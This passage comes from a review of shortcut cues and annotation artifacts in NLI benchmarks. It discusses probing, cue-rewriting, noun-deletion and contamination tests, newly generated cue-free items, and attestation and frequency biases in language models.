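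A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it to choose a label, so these results don't mean that debiasing failed. A model that judges overlapping sentences correctly may need to register how much they overlap to check whether the word order also fits. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise say that cues that are easier for a probe to detect aren't necessarily bad. But their finding does rule out the simplest account of debiasing, that the model stops representing the cue.

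To show that a model computes an entailment, researchers would have to intervene on its internal states. In the example about the dogs in the field, they would look for a state that represents the relation between "dogs" and "animals", replace it with the corresponding state from a pair of unrelated words, and check whether the answer changes as it should. If it does, the model was using that relation, which the probe results can't establish.

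### Rewriting cues out of test items

*UNMASK*, the August 2026 study by Ravuru and Srivastava, intervenes on the sentences instead. GPT-4o proposed 625 possible cues in MultiNLI, each written as a short program that checks whether an item has the cue. After removing duplicates and testing which cues predict a label, the researchers kept ten. GPT-4o then rewrote items to remove a cue without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the label. The effect of a cue is the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the cue's label:

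$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x_j^{\text{rewritten}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\big]$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for a label by more than 3 points and the drop is statistically significant. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The largest effect came from removing the overlap between premises and hypotheses that share more than two words, which lowered BERT's probability for entailment by 15 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 7.9 points.

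Errors in the rewriting could produce effects of this size. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten NLI items and judged that 45 had kept their label. The other five were borderline (in one, "never" had become "rarely"), and the errors tended to turn entailments and contradictions into neutral items. If a tenth of the rewritten contradictions were neutral, a perfect model would lower its average probability for contradiction by 10 points, which is more than BERT's change for negation. If the five borderline items kept their labels, this problem does not arise.

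The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both received the same rewritten items. Three combinations of words that signal contradiction affected BERT but had no significant effect on RoBERTa. One pairs a premise containing a word such as "there" or "is" with a hypothesis containing "no" or "none". Faulty rewriting would have affected both models, so it can't easily explain the difference.

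The tenth cue, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest statistical link to its label but failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data needn't influence a model. But the test was probably too small to detect the effect. It had only 27 usable items for this cue, and BERT's probability for contradiction fell by 7.4 points, more than for some cues that passed.

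They also used the cues for debiasing. A version of product of experts that gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while lowering its accuracy on matched MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. Retraining only BERT's final layer on data balanced for the cues reduced the cues' measured effect by 62%, but it lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and brought no comparable gain on the harder tests. So a model can become less sensitive to cues without getting better at the inferences that the cues had replaced.

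Changing the pretrained model made a bigger difference than any of the debiasing methods. The table shows accuracy on non-entailed HANS items after ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, averaged over three runs.

| Non-entailed HANS items | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |

BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on MultiNLI, which has few items that contradict the overlap rules. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, mostly avoided the lexical overlap rule, while BERT mostly followed it. Whether a training set has a gap therefore depends partly on what the model already learned in pretraining. RoBERTa still got most of the subsequence and constituent items wrong, although BERT's results after HANS-like items were added to its training data show that a similar network can learn to label them.

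## Whether large language models still depend on the cues

Most of the models described so far learned NLI from a benchmark's own training set, which is full of cues. A large language model can do the task without that training, given a prompt that contains both sentences and asks whether the first entails the second. It need not have learned that "nobody" signals contradiction in SNLI. But its training data covers a large part of the web and may include the benchmark's test items and their labels, so memorization could also produce a high score.

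A prompted model may still have been trained on NLI data. Developers teach models to follow instructions partly with collections of older datasets, such as FlanV2, which includes a version of SNLI. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested whether models link the grammatical pattern of an instruction to the task it usually comes with. On the SNLI task, OLMo-2-7B scored 61% when the instruction used a pattern from that task and 46% when it used one from another task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 84% and 81%. Because these patterns are in the instruction rather than the hypothesis, the results are only indirect evidence about annotation artifacts.

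### Removing all the nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether eight language models depend on cues or on remembered items. Four of the models have public weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and they reached the other four through online services (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). Only Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the eight don't include the strongest models available in November 2026.

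The method deletes every word of one class, such as nouns, from both sentences, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" becomes "The visited the". In earlier experiments by Talman and others, people found many such items difficult or impossible to label, yet fine-tuned models still labelled most of them correctly. A model that does this must either have memorised the items or be using something in the remaining words.

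The measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy after the deletion, and $c$ is chance, which is 33.3% with three labels. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 73.3% with the nouns deleted, so it retained (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or 70%, of its above-chance accuracy.

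Damaged sentences also push models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items and retained only 22% by ordinary accuracy. To cancel any constant preference for one answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score over all the items from its score on each item. By this *centred accuracy*, DeepSeek retained 49%. Mistral and Grok do not return scores, so their retention is based on ordinary accuracy and may be too low.

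The second benchmark in the table is ANLI (Adversarial NLI). Its annotators tried to write hypotheses that a strong model would get wrong, which leaves less room for the usual cues. The table includes RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model, for comparison, and its ANLI figures come from a larger version.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy, intact (%) | ANLI accuracy, intact (%) | Retained without nouns, MultiNLI (%) | Retained without nouns, ANLI (%) |
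|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Every model that answers directly retained a larger share of its performance on MultiNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Model size made little difference to this share. The larger OLMo scored 10 points higher than the smaller one on intact ANLI items, but the two retained similar shares when the nouns were removed.

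Grok 4.7 is the exception, with 43% and 38%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MultiNLI, but their figures for Mistral are 36% and 23%, so Grok is less exceptional than they suggest. Grok is also only one reasoning model, and it was tested on only the first 400 items of each task.

The contrast between the benchmarks shows that MultiNLI is easier to solve from fragments, but not that hypothesis cues are the reason, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. For example, ANLI items depend more on exact details. Deleting the numbers left the four open models with 96% to 98% of their performance on MultiNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI.

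Hypothesis cues can't fully explain the results on MultiNLI either. OLMo 3 32B retained 39% when given the intact hypothesis and no premise, compared with 70% when given both sentences without nouns. For GPT-4o the figures were 26% and 56%. Unless the hypothesis-only format itself caused errors, much of what the models retained without nouns must come from the rest of the premise, perhaps from verbs that both sentences share.

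### A six-point gap between Easy and Hard items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also split MultiNLI into Easy and Hard items, using a new hypothesis-only classifier that was 54.3% accurate. On intact items, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on Easy and 87.4% on Hard, a gap of 6.2 points. The 2018 models had gaps of 23.5 to 29.5 points on matched MultiNLI.

These gaps aren't directly comparable. The 2018 split used fastText and the test set, while this one used logistic regression and the development set, so the Hard items are different. The 2018 figures are also ordinary accuracies, while the new ones appear to be centred accuracies, since together they average 90.8%, which matches OLMo's centred accuracy and not its ordinary accuracy of 89.3%.

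A gap of 6 points could also come entirely from wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the MultiNLI labels are wrong at random, as in the earlier calculation for SNLI, and OLMo's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. A model with OLMo's overall accuracy would then score 93.6% on Easy and 87.5% on Hard, almost exactly what OLMo scored. These assumptions are rough, but the gap on intact items is not evidence that OLMo follows cues.

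GPT-4o's results on SNLI are harder to explain by label noise. On samples from the 2018 split, Ignatev and colleagues found that it scored 96.3% on Easy and 85.6% on Hard. That gap of 10.7 points is smaller than fine-tuned RoBERTa's gap of 15.8 points on the same items. Label noise of 5% could produce an overall gap of 10.7 points, but GPT-4o's accuracy on neutral items fell by 20 points, from 94.3% to 74.3%, and Vu and colleagues had found that neutral labels are the least likely to be wrong. The size of that drop is uncertain because the sample had only about 70 Hard neutral items.

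Testing a model on damaged items gives better evidence of cue use. If the model falls back on cues when it can't process the sentences properly, its accuracy should drop less on Easy items than on Hard ones, as long as the damage leaves the cue words intact. The table shows the drop on Hard items minus the drop on Easy items, in points, so a negative number means that accuracy dropped more on Easy items.

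| Change to the MultiNLI items | OLMo 3 32B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Words shuffled | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Premise removed | 18.1 | 17.0 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | −2.3 to −4.4 | −2.3 to −4.4 |

The last row gives the range for these two models and Qwen3.8-27B, which showed the same pattern but a smaller advantage without nouns (2.0 points). Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues for contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore take the reversal as a sign that the models had been using those words as cues.

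The reversal is weaker evidence than the first three rows because the contradiction often depends on the "not". Without that word, a careful reader would get the original label wrong too.

The other five models showed no such consistent pattern on MultiNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on Easy items without nouns, DeepSeek showed a reliable Easy advantage only without the premise, and Mistral and Grok showed none. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave the reason open. The three models with the pattern may have learned from MultiNLI's training set or similar data. They have the three highest MultiNLI scores of the eight, slightly above that of RoBERTa, which was trained on that set. This is a guess, because nobody has checked the three models' full training data for MultiNLI.

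### Remembered test items

If the models do well on damaged MultiNLI items because they memorized the benchmark, there should be signs that it was in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such signs in three ways.

- They masked a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen restored it about equally often for MultiNLI (29%) and for the three rounds of ANLI (27% to 34%).
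- They measured how much probability OLMo and Qwen assign to the least expected words of each item, since familiar text contains fewer surprises. For OLMo, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar. Qwen showed no such pattern.
- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for sequences of 13 words from the benchmarks. They found 21% of the MultiNLI premises, compared with 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses rarely appeared for either benchmark (1% to 4%).

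ANLI therefore has the more familiar text, yet models retain less of their accuracy on it. Within each benchmark, models did no better on damaged items whose premise was in the training data than on other damaged items. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4.

These checks detect only word-for-word copies, and the search covered the training data of an older OLMo model. Nobody outside the companies can run such a search for the hosted models. Ruling out memorization in those models requires test items that can't have been in their training data.

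### New items in MultiNLI's style

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore built 368 new items. Most premises are sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for them. For 168 items, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and were given examples from its training set. For 148, their instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

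A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items correctly and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. The second figure is above chance, so "cue-free" means free only of the known cues. The table shows the eight models' results.

| Model | Intact, MultiNLI-style (%) | Intact, cue-free (%) | Retained without nouns, MultiNLI-style (%) | Retained without nouns, cue-free (%) |
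|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 | 98.0 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 |

The strongest evidence against memorisation is that all eight models retained more on the new MultiNLI-style items than on MultiNLI itself. If they had coped with damaged MultiNLI items by remembering them, they should have done worse on the new ones.

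The results also show that the models use cues. All eight retained more accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. Removing the nouns lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on the MultiNLI-style items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the other MultiNLI-style items, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. Grok 4.7 was one of the seven, so reasoning before answering doesn't prevent a model from using cues on damaged sentences.

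The comparison between the two styles is less certain than the eight matching results suggest. With so few items, the margin of error on each model's difference is roughly 16 points, and only the differences for Qwen and the two OLMo models exceed it. All eight models labelled the same items, so a chance quirk in those items would affect every result. Cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which might make them harder to label without nouns.

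When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed. The seven models tested this way retained 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the cue-free ones. But 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions contain a negation, compared with none of the cue-free ones. If about a third of the items are contradictions, deleting those negations could by itself lower a careful reader's retention by up to 20 points, about the size of the reversal.

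All eight models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items, more than 50 points above the hypothesis-only classifier. This is evidence that they can also draw inferences. The models could still have used cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap, but they can't have relied mainly on the known hypothesis cues.

The models that rely on the cues when the nouns are missing hardly need them when the sentences are intact. No model got more than three of the 168 intact MultiNLI-style items wrong, and 58 of the 168 are Hard, so no model's Easy-Hard gap can be larger than about 5 points. This fits the earlier result for RoBERTa with "Something is happening" as every premise.

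The high scores depend partly on how the researchers chose the items. Fourteen volunteers, none a native English speaker, labelled the generated items, usually with one person per item. The researchers kept only the 85.6% of items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. The remaining items are clear-cut, unlike many in MultiNLI, which probably explains much of the gap between Grok 4.7's 98.2% on the new MultiNLI-style items and its 71.8% on MultiNLI itself. Each task also used only one prompt template, and another wording could change the absolute scores.

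A model that scores well on clear items can still answer inconsistently. Zgreabăn and colleagues found that two smaller models, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, labelled items inconsistently after a program replaced a word that both sentences shared.

### Cues in hypotheses that language models write

The labels of the new MultiNLI-style items can be guessed more often than MultiNLI's (65.5% against 54.3%), although a machine wrote the items. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. When they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it was 86% to 96% accurate on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's.

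The hypotheses the models write are more repetitive than those written by SNLI's 2,500 crowd workers. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that the people were in a swimming pool. The word "swimming" occurs in about 16,000 of its hypotheses, 92% of them contradictions, so roughly a third of all its contradictions mention swimming. A Naive Bayes classifier given only the ten most informative words was over 60% accurate on each model's data but barely beat the most-frequent-label baseline on SNLI.

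Some of the cues in hypotheses written by large language models also appear in those written by people. A BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses, without the premises, scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI's. The large language models may have learned these habits from SNLI, or the same instructions may lead people and models to the same easy solutions. The models probably did not copy hypotheses directly, because theirs share few words with SNLI's hypotheses for the same premises.

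A dataset with these cues can be nearly solvable without the premises and still have accurate labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Telling the model to avoid cues helps, as the cue-free items show, but it isn't always enough. When Chomphooyod and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 instructions to avoid cues for SEA-NLI, only 2% of its items passed their first filter, though that filter also rejected items that a full NLI model could solve.

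### Hypotheses that are true in the world

A language model can also judge a hypothesis without the premise by using facts it learned in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the questions contain no useful word cues. Yet five language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, most likely because they had learned the relevant biology in training.

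In NLI, this knowledge can lead to wrong answers. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, use the term *attestation bias* for a model's tendency to say that a premise entails a hypothesis because the training text supports the hypothesis. In one of their items, the premise is "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the premise with "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the hypothesis, and counted how often models still answered "entailment".

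McKenna and colleagues tested models with random premises that, unlike Elazar and colleagues', kept the names from the original, so the premise and hypothesis were still about the same person or place. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they considered the hypothesis true.

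McKenna and colleagues checked the replaced premises and found that about a tenth did entail their hypotheses. Whether some others do is debatable, because entailment benchmarks let readers use background knowledge. But these problems alone don't explain why the answer depends so strongly on whether the model classifies the hypothesis as true.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, measured the bias in four newer models as a difference between two probabilities:

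$$\text{AttBias} = P(\text{entail} \mid \text{attested}) - P(\text{entail} \mid \text{not attested})$$

A hypothesis counts as attested if the model says it is true. On items with replaced premises, the right answer is always "no entailment", so a model that ignored its knowledge of the hypothesis would score about zero. The researchers tested each model with ordinary prompts, with prompts that show step-by-step reasoning, and after extra training. The training pairs were valid inferences with false content, such as inferring "Steve Jobs died in London" from "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", so remembering facts didn't help.

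| Attestation bias (points) | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in every model but never eliminated it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that step-by-step answers to syllogisms often end up justifying whichever conclusion is believable. Both studies used prompting to elicit the reasoning, and the syllogism study limited it to 512 tokens.

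Stronger models have largely overcome belief bias on syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models judged more than 95% of the arguments correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%, so belief bias could have caused very few errors. The 14 models averaged 81.7%, so the weaker ones still made many mistakes.

A model's stored knowledge can still override a text it has been told to rely on. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested models that grade answers against a reference answer. Grading became unreliable when the researchers swapped in a reference that conflicted with a model's stored knowledge, but accuracy fell only slightly when the new reference agreed with it. The models could therefore follow the instructions, but they gave their stored knowledge more weight than the reference.

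This bias makes hypothesis-only results harder to interpret for language models than for the classifiers of 2018. Without the premise, GPT-4o retained 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI but only 26% on MultiNLI, although ANLI has weaker word cues. Many ANLI hypotheses are about facts from Wikipedia, some of which GPT-4o may have learned in training.

### Frequent words and general words

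McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that comes from ordinary text rather than from annotators. Models are more likely to answer "entailment" if the verb phrase in the hypothesis is more common than the one in the premise. This bias often leads to the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "whisper" entails "talk", and "talk" is more common.

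Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split a test set by whether this rule gives the right answer. They scored models by AUC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates entailed pairs from the others. Four prompted models scored 8 to 14 points lower where the rule misleads, and after fine-tuning the drop was 16 to 25 points. Some of the drop could be because the pairs where the rule misleads are harder for anyone, which can't be checked without human scores on both halves.

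The drop grew after fine-tuning almost entirely because scores rose on items where the rule works. Llama-3-8B improved from 74.0 to 85.2 on those items but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on the others. The training data were the same kind of false but valid inferences that had reduced attestation bias in these four models, so training that made the models rely less on remembered facts also made them rely more on word frequency.
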